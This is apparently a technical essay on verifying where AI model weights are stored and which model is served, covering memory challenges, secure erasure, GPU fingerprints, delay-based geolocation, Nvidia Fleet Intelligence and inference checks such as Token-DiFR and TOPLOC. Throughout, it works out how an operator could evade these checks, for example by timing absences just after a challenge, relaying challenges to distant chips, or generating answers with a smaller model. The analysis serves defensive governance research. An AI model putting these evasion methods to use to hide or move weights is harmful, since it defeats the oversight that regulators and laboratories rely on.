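*Compressed and rounded weights.* Weights have patterns that filler lacks, so lossless compression often saves something like 30% on weights in two-byte formats. A compressed copy still contains all the weights, so the claim that they are present still holds, but the GPU has to unpack them before it can answer. A chip with only a rounded file can't answer questions about the original, so a verifier that permits rounding would have to register the rounded file separately.

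*Identical replicas.* A popular model may run on hundreds of identical groups of chips, and any of them could answer a challenge meant for another. The GPU fingerprint that Monfared and colleagues add to their test identifies only the type of GPU, so it can't distinguish one group from another.

Filler can help because the verifier can give each chip different random data. Suppose each 80 GB chip holds 70 GB of weights and 6 GB of its own filler, and the hash reads from both in an unpredictable order. A helper elsewhere could still stand in for one missing chip by holding a copy of its filler, but it wouldn't have room for a second chip's filler. The operator would therefore need about as many helpers as missing chips, which removes most of the saving.

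### Filling the rest of the memory

Filler can also show that nothing else is loaded, by taking up the memory that the weights leave free. If the weights take up 70 GB of an 80 GB chip, the filler takes up the remaining 10 GB or so.

The idea comes from work on small devices such as wireless sensors. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to install clean software on a device that might contain malware, without looking for the malware. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill the device's writable memory, and the device overwrites that memory with them and sends them back. A device that can return all the bits must have stored them, which leaves no room for anything else. The verifier then sends the new software.

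Perito and Tsudik call this a proof of secure erasure. Its security doesn't depend on the malware's computing power, but it requires unmodified hardware, no outside help for the device during the exchange, and two small routines in read-only memory, one for receiving and one for sending. They contrast it with the proofs of possession used in cloud storage because a sensor must also show that it stores nothing else.

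*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines secure memory erasure as requiring that, at some moment in every successful run, a variable in the device's memory equals one in the verifier's memory and is as large as all the memory the device can write to. This covers only that moment, so the device may have held something else before it and may load something else afterward.

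The assumption that the device gets no outside help fails for a data-centre GPU, which is connected to host memory, disks and a fast network. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) weakens this assumption. It presents three protocols and proves them secure even when the device has outside accomplices, provided that communication with them is relatively slow. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), the version that uses random data still has to send an amount of data that grows with the size of the memory. Some older protocols need less work but erase less of the memory, in one case only a small fraction.

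*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports that the engineering firm Amodo Design has tried the approach on data-centre hardware. Filling a rack's memory, about 500 TB, with random data sent over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. Amodo therefore has the machine generate the data itself from a short seed, using a method from Bursuc and colleagues. But a machine that can generate the data might delete it and generate it again when the verifier asks.

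The method makes each stored value a hash of several earlier values, so that replacing a missing one means recomputing a long chain of others. Amodo assumed a time limit of one millisecond. The processor it tested could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, and Amodo arranged the data so that replacing a value would take at least 65,536. The machine must discard any value that would take fewer hashes to replace. In an early design for 130 GiB of memory, it computed about 2,000 values for each one it kept, and filling the memory would have taken 61 hours.

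Dividing the memory into chunks and computing them in parallel made filling it much faster. From tests on H200 GPUs, samdorey estimates that filling all the memory in one compute tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take about 43 minutes, excluding the disks. Including the disks could take more than a day. In a small trial on a 2 GB Raspberry Pi, the software overwrote more than 1,900 MB. Amodo expects that on a large machine it would be unable to overwrite less than 1 GiB, mostly because the operating system and drivers need memory to run.

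Filling only the space beside a running model should be much easier than wiping a whole machine. Sending 10 GB over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 0.2 seconds. The verifier can generate the data from a secret seed and keep only the seed. The operator has to store every byte because it can't regenerate the data without the seed, so the test doesn't need an elaborate arrangement of hashes.

But the model needs that space to store its users' conversations. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each token of a conversation takes up about 0.33 MB at two bytes per number, so 10 GB holds around 30,000 tokens. The operator would have to move this data to host memory before the check and back afterwards, which would take about 0.16 seconds each way over PCIe. Users might notice a short pause. Keeping the space filled permanently would leave the model almost no memory for conversations.

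Compression is a bigger problem here than in a test of presence. Perito and Tsudik mention an attack on earlier software checks in which malware made room for itself by compressing the device's legitimate code. An operator who compressed 70 GB of weights by 30% would free 21 GB, twice the space the verifier was trying to fill. The verifier would have to count the weights at their compressed size and require the operator to keep them compressed during the check.

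Another difficulty is that a GPU with full memory can still do some work. The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* proposes "memory exhaustion protocols", which keep a GPU's memory full of filler data over a period and audit it so often that a GPU missing most of the filler would spend all its time answering. In theory, a program can use full memory as working space if it restores the contents afterwards (catalytic computation), but according to the note this is probably not very useful for cheating.

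A more practical attack is to offload data or work to the host's CPU and disk. The note leaves open whether the protocol would withstand this attack on an H100, and suggests basing the audits on matrix multiplication, where a GPU has a bigger advantage over a CPU. It also sketches a version in which the GPU does permitted work during the audits, but this relies on cryptographically disguising the program, which would slow it enormously. Current sensors like the one Kimpson tested address the question of where the weights are from outside the chip.

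### How often to check

A memory test shows only that data was present when the challenge arrived. Between challenges, an operator could overwrite the weights, use the chip for something else and then reload them. Since weights don't change during use, the operator doesn't have to save them first. Reloading 60 GB from host memory takes about a second.

Monfared and colleagues draw each waiting time uniformly between zero and a maximum T, which they set at 120 seconds. The average wait is therefore 60 seconds. For an absence of length d that starts at a random moment, once the checks have been running for a while, the chance of escaping notice is:

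P(missed) = (1 − d/T)², for d up to T

The square appears because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. The time left until the next check has density (2/T)(1 − x/T), and integrating it from d to T gives the formula. If T is 120 seconds, the verifier misses a 30-second absence 56% of the time.

This is too optimistic, because the operator answers the challenges and so knows when the last one came. It can raise its chance of escaping detection to 1 − d/T, or 75% for a 30-second absence, by starting the absence immediately after a challenge. Waiting longer lowers that chance. If 100 seconds have passed without a challenge, the next one must come within 20.

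The verifier could draw the waiting times from an exponential distribution instead. The time since the last check then doesn't help predict when the next one will come, and the chance of missing an absence of length d is e^(−d/m), where m is the average wait. The table compares the two schedules, both with an average wait of 60 seconds.

| Length of absence | Uniform waits, random start | Uniform waits, start just after a check | Exponential waits, any start |
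|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 84% missed | 92% missed | 85% missed |
| 30 s | 56% | 75% | 61% |
| 60 s | 25% | 50% | 37% |
| 120 s | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Monfared and colleagues found no practical advantage in exponential waiting times. But if an operator plans each absence around the last check, exponential waits work better for absences shorter than about 96 seconds, and uniform waits work better for longer ones because they guarantee a check within two minutes.

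Either schedule would probably catch an operator who did this regularly. With uniform waits, the chance that ten 30-second absences all go undetected, if each starts just after a check, is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Shortening the average wait also helps. With T at 10 seconds, the checks catch every absence longer than 10 seconds, and if each check takes 21 ms, they take up about 0.4% of the chip's time.

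No challenge schedule can detect copying, because the weights stay in memory while they are copied. Sending 70 GB of weights out over PCIe takes about 1.1 seconds and uses roughly 2% of the H100's memory bandwidth, and a challenge during that time would show all the weights in place.

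## Identifying the chip that answers and where it stands

A memory test ends when the GPU returns one short digest, which doesn't identify the GPU that computed it. So the machine at the approved address can relay the challenge to another machine that holds the same weights. Only the nonces and the digest cross the link between them, so its bandwidth hardly matters.

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so each 100 km between the two machines adds at least one millisecond to the round trip. An identical GPU 1,000 km away adds at least 10 ms. A time limit set to catch the 350 ms gap that Monfared and colleagues measured could easily allow the extra 10 ms. A GPU 300 metres away in the next hall adds about three microseconds, far less than the normal variation in network delay.

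Monfared and colleagues accept such relays between GPUs of the same model, which is reasonable for their purpose of checking whether GPU capacity is in use. A second H100 that answers has its memory full of filler, so it can't run a large model at the same time.

Suppose a laboratory has approved a data centre in Frankfurt, but the operator has moved the weights to H100s in another country. Those H100s would pass the check, even though the laboratory wanted to detect such a move. To detect relocation, the verifier needs a measurement that only the approved chip can produce, and a limit on how far away that chip can be.

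### Rounding errors that depend on the chip model

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 if the computer adds the last two numbers first, and to 0.6000000000000001 if it adds the first two first. A GPU multiplying matrices adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip's design and on the routine that Nvidia's software libraries select for it. The rounding errors are therefore the same on two H100s but different on another GPU model.

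Monfared and colleagues turn these errors into a fingerprint. The GPU runs a fixed input through a fixed series of layers several times, with the data grouped into batches of different shapes so that the library selects different routines. The differences between the results form an error vector E, which the GPU hashes into a short identifier, R. It then uses R as a key to generate one block of mask for each block j of the filler data (CHAL), and combines the two with XOR, a bit-by-bit operation:

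CHAL_GPU[j] = CHAL[j] ⊕ mask_j

The rest of the memory test uses the masked data. A chip of the wrong model computes a different R, so its masks and digest are wrong. Masking also makes the chip read all of CHAL.

Monfared and colleagues say this is not a secure binding. One weakness is that R is the same for every H100 running the same software. Unless the verifier changed the input each time, an operator could compute R once on a borrowed H100 and supply it to a different chip with fast enough memory. A library update that changed the choice of routines would presumably change R too, so the verifier would have to track software versions.

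This fingerprint could help a customer who has paid for H100s and suspects that the operator has supplied a cheaper chip. Other researchers have used the same rounding differences to lock a model's weights to one type of hardware. But since all H100s round the same way, the laboratory with weights in Frankfurt needs a fingerprint that differs between individual chips.

### Races between processor cores

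An H200 has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), blocks of cores that work in parallel. They can all add to a shared counter in memory, but only one at a time. If many SMs try at once, the order in which they succeed depends partly on small differences that manufacturing leaves in each chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, use that order as a fingerprint:

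1. The verifier sends a seed, a number from which each SM generates its own random choices.
2. Each SM uses the seed to pick one of its threads and a short delay.
3. After the delay, the thread adds one to the shared counter and records the value it found there, which is its place in the queue.
4. The SMs repeat this over many rounds, synchronising from time to time, and the GPU joins all the records together.

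The idea of racing for a counter comes from Hohentanner and colleagues, who studied it as a privacy risk in web browsers. Tee and Happel improved it by trial and error, because Nvidia doesn't publish enough about how its chips work internally for them to derive the best version.

The researchers rented 24 H200s through the marketplace vast.ai and ran the function ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They compared two fingerprints by summing the absolute differences between corresponding entries. For each chip and seed, they registered eight runs and tested the other two by finding the closest registered fingerprint made with the same seed. The closest match came from the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used two test runs and kept the closer match, accuracy rose to 100% (95% confidence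 interval 98.5% to 100%).

These results are good for a first attempt and show that software alone can tell apart chips of the same model, but they are not yet good enough for a large site. With an error rate of 1.2%, checking 1,000 chips once a day would produce about 12 wrong identifications daily. The interval for paired runs still allows an error rate of 1.5%, or 15 a day, so only a bigger trial could show how much pairing helps.

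The experiment was also easier than a real check, because every test run came from one of the 24 registered chips and the method only had to pick the closest match. A verifier who expects chip 17 needs a cut-off distance to decide whether a reply is close enough to chip 17's record, because the reply might have come from an unregistered chip. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same chip occasionally differ a lot, so a strict cut-off would reject some genuine replies from chip 17, while a loose one would make substitution easier. An operator with many spare H200s could also look for the one most like chip 17. The experiment compared 276 pairs of chips, whereas a site with 10,000 chips has about 50 million.

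### Why the seed has to change

Tee and Happel make the fingerprint depend on the seed, and the verifier uses each seed once. If a chip had only one fingerprint, the operator could record it at the first challenge, move the chip and send the recording to answer every later challenge. In a further test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, fingerprints made with different seeds differed clearly.

The seeds must also be hard to guess. An operator running the function day and night could record nearly 30,000 seeds a day, so it would cover a million possible seeds in about five weeks. With 64-bit seeds there are too many to record, provided the verifier's own list stays secret.

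Preparing that list takes time because someone has to run every seed on every chip before the chip is sold. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds, each seed takes about 23 seconds, so enough seeds for one check a day over five years would take almost 12 hours per chip. One check a minute, which is practical for a memory test, would require 141 days of measurement per chip for one year of checks. Fingerprint checks will probably have to be much rarer than memory checks, or use fewer registration runs and accept more errors.

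A harder problem is that the operator has the chip and the code, so it can collect as many examples as it likes and might train a program on them to predict the chip's fingerprint for new seeds. Tee and Happel say that the method is secure only if nobody can do this fast enough, and that finding out would probably take several rounds of attempts to break it. They suggest keeping a stock of different fingerprinting functions, some of them secret, so that an operator who has defeated the known ones can't be sure of defeating the next. Each chip's results for the secret functions would still have to be registered in advance, while a trusted party still has the chip.

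It is also unclear how long a fingerprint lasts. The 24 chips didn't go through years of use, transport, power cuts or large changes in temperature between registration and testing. If any of these alters the order of the races, a verifier could measure the effect and correct for it, or register each chip under several conditions.

### A map of memory delays

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, consider a cloud customer who can run programs on a rented GPU but has no access to its firmware, serial number or signing keys. Their program measures how long each SM waits for data from different parts of memory. One SM at a time follows a chain of addresses in which each read must finish before the next can start. The reads skip the SM's private cache, so each request crosses the chip's internal network. An SM closer to the data gets it slightly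 sooner, and the delays for all the SMs form a map of the chip.

The map barely changed during a six-hour test on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. The program took 358 snapshots, about one a minute, while the GPU was fully busy with more than 26 GiB of its memory in use. For a typical SM, the delay varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and every snapshot had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. On a second card, the RTX PRO 6000, the map stayed nearly the same whether the test filled 60, 80 or 90 GiB. The six-hour run was continuous and the load was constant, so it doesn't show whether the map stays the same after a restart or a move.

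A second version of the program also bypasses the shared cache and reads from 64 places spread across the GPU's main memory. An algorithm then looks for groups of SMs that read the same places quickly.

| GPU | Groups of SMs | Extra delay when crossing between groups |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | One | None |
| H200 | 66 and 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 74 and 74, one group on each of its two dies | 30 cycles (15.5 nanoseconds) |

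If a provider charged for a B200 but supplied a V100, the V100 would produce the wrong pattern. But the H200 and B200 differ mainly in their number of streaming multiprocessors. The H100 has the same processor design as the H200, with different memory, so this test alone would probably miss an H100 sold as an H200.

Alpay and Alpay also report that a classifier assigned measurements to the right chip with 100% accuracy. The two chips were different products, the RTX 5090 with 170 SMs and the RTX PRO 6000 with 188. The classifier used the shape of each SM's delays, with differences in overall level removed, but the two products could easily differ in shape as well. The result therefore doesn't show that the map can tell two H200s apart. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and cite earlier work on GPU side channels for evidence about chips of the same model. Tee and Happel's experiment is better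 evidence that such chips differ measurably, though it used races instead of memory delays.

A cloud customer can measure the map on the first day without any factory record. If the map later changes, the job has probably moved to another chip. But a chip gives the same map every time, with no seed to vary it, so a host that has seen the map once could submit the recorded numbers instead of new ones. The results go into a certificate containing hashes of the program, its settings and the measurements, so anybody can check whether they were altered afterwards. This check doesn't detect measurements that were already false when they were hashed, and Alpay and Alpay describe their guarantees as suited to cooperative hosts.

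### Locating a machine by its delay

To locate a machine, several computers at known places, called landmarks, each time a round trip to it. If the shortest round trip from a landmark takes ρ, the machine must be inside a disk around that landmark with radius

r = ½ ρ κ c

where c is the speed of light and κ is about 2/3, because light travels at about two thirds of that speed in fibre. The half is there because the signal goes out and back. This gives 100 km of radius for each millisecond. The machine has to be in the area where all the disks overlap, so a claimed location outside any one of them is false.

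An operator can delay its machine's replies, which enlarges the disks within which the machine could be, but it can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A short round trip is therefore strong evidence that whatever replied is nearby. A long one shows very little, because an operator with smuggled chips in a forbidden country can claim that they are in the permitted one on a bad connection. A regulator would have to put the burden of proof on the operator and count a chip as present only when a landmark in the permitted area gets a fast reply.

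The value of κ leaves a small gap because radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light. An operator using a chain of radio links could be 50% farther away than the formula allows.

Alpay and Alpay tried the method on three rented machines:

| Machine | Landmarks used | Radius of the smallest disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Rejected 9 of 11 candidate locations |
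| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the declared site; rejected 11 of 11 decoys |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the declared site; rejected 11 of 11 decoys |

Two locations passed in the first run, Sofia itself and Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away. Alpay and Alpay had to use other evidence, such as which company owned the network address, to rule out Reykjavik. Later they timed connections to the rented machine from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. The nearest device to the B200 got a reply in 0.79 ms, which gives the 79 km disk. The improvement came mostly from having a landmark close by, and the V100 result was looser because its nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

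One of the 169 devices that reached the B200 recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered location. That location was evidently wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded the device because its measurement was inconsistent with the others. Discarding outliers works when errors are accidental and rare, but an operator could set up several devices with false coordinates, so a regulator would want to use devices it controls.

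Landmarks are not especially expensive. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used servers rented from Google as landmarks.

### Slow fingerprints and fast clocks

A delay measurement locates whatever sent the reply, which in the B200 run was an open network port on the host. The GPU's memory map was obtained separately, and the certificate joined the two by hashing them together. A host at the declared site could therefore answer the timing messages while a GPU in another country produced the map. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a relay because a stand-in chip has a different map, but the stand-in doesn't need the right map if the real chip can send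 it.

The alternative, proposed by Tee and Happel, is to time the fingerprint. The chip must return the correct fingerprint within the signal's travel time plus the time the computation normally takes, which is about 2.9 seconds. If the operator can run the computation in 1% less time than the verifier assumes, the operator gains 29 ms, and the chip could be 2,900 km farther away than claimed without being detected. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so a chip registered for use in Malaysia could be in southern China. If the computation takes 7% less time, the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

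Tee and Happel mention that an operator could seek such gains by running the chip above its normal clock speed or by rewriting the program. They don't report how much the running time varied between honest runs, but any normal variation helps the operator in the same way. To keep the hidden distance below 100 km, the verifier would have to predict the running time to within a millisecond, or about one part in 2,900. This is difficult because GPUs adjust their clock speed as their temperature and power use change.

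Most proposals for locating chips avoid the problem by having the chip sign the reply with a secret key. Signing takes much less computation, so it leaves less time in which to hide a delay. But anybody who extracts the key can sign from anywhere. Tee and Happel turned to fingerprints because an attacker with laboratory equipment, such as a focused ion beam, might be able to extract it. Using a key for location and a fingerprint for identity doesn't solve this, because an operator with the extracted key could leave a small machine at the approved site to sign the timed messages while the real chip supplied the fingerprint from thousands of kilometres away.

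It might be better to cut the fingerprint into short pieces and time each one. With 290 pieces of 10 ms, a 1% speedup on each piece would hide only 10 km of distance. The verifier would send a new seed for each piece and identify the chip using only the pieces that came back in time. One piece would contain too little information to identify a chip, but a few hundred might be enough. This would need new experiments, since short races could be noisier than long ones, and delays on the public internet vary by more than 0.1 ms.

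The verifier also has to check that the chip producing the fingerprint is the one holding the weights. Otherwise, the registered chip could supply fingerprints while a neighbouring chip held the weights and answered the memory test. Using the fingerprint as a key for hashing the weights, much as Monfared and colleagues use their identifier for the chip model, would not rule this out, because the key is only a few bytes long and the registered chip could send it to its neighbour in microseconds. The key would also have to be exact to the last bit, so the chip would first have to correct the small differences in the fingerprint between runs.

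Alternating thousands of very short races with short stretches of hashing would force the two chips to exchange thousands of messages. At one or two microseconds each, 10,000 exchanges would add 10 to 20 ms, which a verifier in the building could detect. But each race would then have to start from a seed that depended on the previous stretch of hashing, and the verifier can only check seeds it registered in advance.

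### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, generally available since May, reports on the identity and location of the company's chips (NVIDIA, 2026). The operator installs an open-source program, called the agent, on each host, and the agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and some cloud companies will have to install it.

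To identify each GPU, the agent reads its serial number and another built-in identifier. Software reports these values, and they can be wrong. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention a since-corrected fault that gave several GB200 GPUs the same serial number. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service also uses cryptographic attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about itself, on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service doesn't use attestation on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. None of these methods uses a physical fingerprint, so identification depends on software readings or on a key staying inside the chip.

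The service's method of establishing location is less clear. NVIDIA has said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, so the location has to come from the network or the operator. In December 2025, TRT World reported that the software would estimate location from communication delays with NVIDIA's own servers, using the chips' confidential-computing functions. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* described the method as about as accurate as IP geolocation, which looks up a machine's public internet address in a database. That is often enough to identify a country, but an operator can get around an address lookup by routing its traffic through another country.

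NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the host's public internet address among the data the agent collects, but no delays to landmarks. The company could still time the agent's messages when they arrive at its servers. The release notes mention measuring the delay between the agent and the service, but they give troubleshooting as the purpose.

The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes as machines in similar locations, such as the same data centre, state or country. According to NVIDIA's *Usage* page for the agent, the operator can enter the zone when enrolling a machine. NVIDIA's *Inventory* page explains that if the operator enters nothing, the dashboard shows the machine as "Unassigned". The zone is therefore the operator's statement about where the machine is. Customers can now download an inventory report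 digitally signed by NVIDIA, but the signature only proves who issued the report, and the zone in it can still be false.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is meant to help customers show American export officials which chips they have and where. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify location during audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. An operator can also stop the agent, or remove its credentials with a single command. An auditor would notice that the machine had stopped reporting but wouldn't learn where it had gone. The planned physical inspections may well prove more reliable than the software.

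Even with perfect locations, Fleet Intelligence would locate chips, not weights. The agent reports how much memory is in use and how busy the GPU is, but not what the memory contains. A reading of 70 GB could come from a laboratory's secret model or from one that anybody can download. If an operator moved a model from one enrolled GPU to another in the same zone, the dashboard would show two healthy chips in the right place, one using less memory than before and the other using more.

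## Checking that the model is in use and that its outputs carry no hidden weights

Tests of memory, identity and location can't detect an approved chip that does almost nothing for the model's users. Fleet Intelligence's activity readings come from software on the operator's host, so a verifier who doesn't trust the host needs other evidence. The verifier can give the chip an extra task and measure how long it takes, or check the answers that users receive. The answers also need checking because an intruder could smuggle the weights out in them.

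### Three puzzles that compete with the model

A GPU that is running a language model has less capacity for other work, so an extra task takes longer. Alongside their memory test, Monfared and colleagues built three such tasks, each aimed at a different part of the chip.

In a hash puzzle, the verifier sends a fresh random number, and the GPU looks for an input that, when combined with that number, gives a hash below a set target. The GPU can only find such an input by trial and error, but the verifier can check it with a single hash. Each thread needs 1 MB of memory for its attempts, so the puzzle takes up memory as well as processor cores.

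Sequential squaring measures how fast the chip can do work that it can't split up. The GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra cores don't speed up a chain. N is the product of two primes that the operator must not learn, because they would allow a shortcut. To prove the result, the GPU derives a prime q from a hash of the inputs and returns π = g^⌊2^T/q⌋ mod N. The verifier computes r, the remainder when 2^T is divided by q, and checks that π^q · g^r equals y modulo N. This takes a few short calculations instead of T squarings. A single chain would leave most of a GPU idle, so the GPU runs a hundred or more at once.

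The third puzzle uses matrix multiplication, which accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models and runs on special units called tensor cores. The GPU derives two matrices from a seed, multiplies them and hashes the product, repeating with new matrices until the hash is below the target. Monfared and colleagues used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns on an H100. One product takes about 70 trillion operations, or roughly 70 ms at the chip's peak speed.

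A verifier without a comparable GPU can use Freivalds' 1977 algorithm to check that C is the product of A and B. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. The two are always equal if C is correct, and differ for at least half of all possible columns if C is wrong. Each multiplication is of a matrix by a single column, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying two matrices. Monfared and colleagues ran the test five times, so a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1 in 32, and the five runs together take about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic of the original multiplication. But the verifier has to receive all of C, which is about 4.3 GB at four bytes per number, and tolerate small rounding errors.

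### A worked acceptance test

The time a GPU takes to solve a hash puzzle is partly random. If each attempt succeeds with a tiny probability p and the GPU makes R attempts per second, the solving time has an exponential distribution with rate λ = Rp. When the average is one second, about 5% of solutions take longer than three seconds even if nothing else is running, so one slow solution is weak evidence that the GPU is doing other work.

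The verifier can instead add up the times for n puzzles. If the sum is S, then 2λS follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, a standard distribution with published tables. The chip passes if

S ≤ χ²(2n, 1−α) / (2λ_min) + n·t₀

where λ_min is the slowest acceptable rate, α is the chance of wrongly failing a chip that just meets it, and t₀ is the network delay per puzzle.

Suppose the verifier sends 20 puzzles, expects one solution per second and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 40 degrees of freedom is 55.76. The time limit is half that, about 27.9 seconds, plus 20 network delays. If each delay is 50 ms, the limit is 28.9 seconds.

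A chip that has lost half its speed to another job would fail this test about 93% of the time, but one that has lost a fifth of its speed would fail only about 28% of the time. To catch 93% of those chips, the verifier would need around 200 puzzles, which take three to four minutes.

### What the slowdown shows

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash puzzles on a T4, an older and much smaller data-centre GPU, first alone and then alongside each of two language models. TinyLlama, which used about 2 GB of memory, delayed the puzzles moderately, and Qwen2.5-7B, which used about 9 GB, delayed them more. Sequential squaring on the T4 also slowed down, by an amount that depended on whether the model relied more on the general-purpose cores or the tensor cores. On the H100, larger models delayed the matrix puzzle more.

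These shifts appear only in plots, so the results establish their direction but don't provide a usable threshold. All three puzzles also noticeably increased power draw in the same ten-minute runs as the memory test, and the hash puzzles and sequential squaring visibly reduced tokens per second.

A fast answer is hard to fake without help from another machine, so the puzzles are a reasonable way to detect unauthorised work on a chip that should be idle. They are less suited to detecting a front, where the verifier suspects that the chip is idle when it should be busy and would look for slow answers as a sign that it is busy. An operator can produce slow answers by waiting before it replies, or by keeping the chip busy with pointless multiplications.

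Even with an honest operator, a slow answer to a puzzle shows only that something is using the chip. Two models of the same size and design would delay the answers by about the same amount. To find out which model is running, the verifier has to check its outputs.

### Replaying an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one partly at random, using numbers generated from a seed. Someone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the choice. Inference verification uses this to check whether an answer came from the declared model, run in the declared way.

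The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in a single pass. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer, so checking one answer in a hundred would add well under 1% to the computing bill.

The rounding differences that give each GPU model its fingerprint also make an exact match too much to expect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-weight model gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

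Their own method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token is from the one the verifier would have chosen. Common serving software adds noise from the seed to each token's score and picks the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, g_i is the noise, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The verifier computes the same totals and subtracts the total for the token the provider sent from the highest total. The difference is zero if the provider sent the token with the highest total. Rounding probably explains a difference of 0.01, but it can't easily explain a difference of 5. The verifier caps extreme differences, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with results from honest runs.

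Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's. They report accuracy as AUC, which measures how well a test separates two groups (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When the provider had rounded the weights from two bytes to half a byte each, Token-DiFR detected it with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detection was harder when the provider had rounded only the stored working data for the conversation, and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

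The smallest changes sometimes went undetected. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest examples came from both A100 and H200 GPUs, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It could detect the change when the verifier and the provider used the same type of GPU and the same software. Permitting more kinds of hardware therefore makes it slightly easier for a dishonest provider to avoid detection.

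Such checks would already have been useful. Karvonen and colleagues mention tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version in their tool use. Anthropic has disclosed a fault that degraded its service for weeks before anyone detected it. A cloud customer running an open model can apply Token-DiFR without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from token selection.

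Replaying an answer requires the weights, so a regulator faces the same difficulty here as with memory tests. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the regulator check an answer without the weights, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a recent system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight model, or about 15 days for a 500-token answer.

### Comparing the model's intermediate results

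Comparing tokens can miss small changes to a model, since a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original. The model's intermediate results, called activations, change a little even when the token doesn't. A provider can record a compact summary of the activations while it generates an answer, and the verifier can compare that summary with one it computes itself.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves a summary of the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least. The saved summary takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for all the activations in that layer. The verifier recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. It accepts up to 38 differences.

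| What the provider ran | Differences out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The declared model on an A100 or on RTX 4090 consumer GPUs | At most 20 |
| The declared model with various software for one of its main steps | At most 28 |
| The declared model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, with no false alarms or misses. The wide gaps in the table make this believable for changes this large. But they set the limits after studying errors from the same experiments, so accuracy may be lower in future ones. They also say that rounding the arithmetic to one byte leaves only a small margin, and that slight retraining would be much harder to detect.

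*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of TOPLOC, in training a model with the help of computers whose owners the organisers had no reason to trust. Validators used TOPLOC to check the text these computers generated, which was up to 100 times faster than generating it. They could check a random selection of batches, pay for valid ones and penalise invalid ones. Cheating on any batch was risky because nobody knew which ones would be checked.

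Karvonen and colleagues developed a similar method, Activation-DiFR, which multiplies the activations by a random matrix to compress thousands of numbers into a few. It detected weights rounded to 4 bits from two tokens, with an AUC above 0.999, and needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods for the same accuracy. To detect rounded working data in Qwen3-30B-A3B, it needed as many as 16 to 20 tokens.

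Both methods share a weakness, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge and Karvonen and colleagues emphasise. A provider can generate the answer with a smaller model, then run the declared model over the finished text once and record the activations. These will match the verifier's, because the verifier makes the same pass. The summary therefore shows that somebody ran the declared model over the text, but a different model may have generated it.

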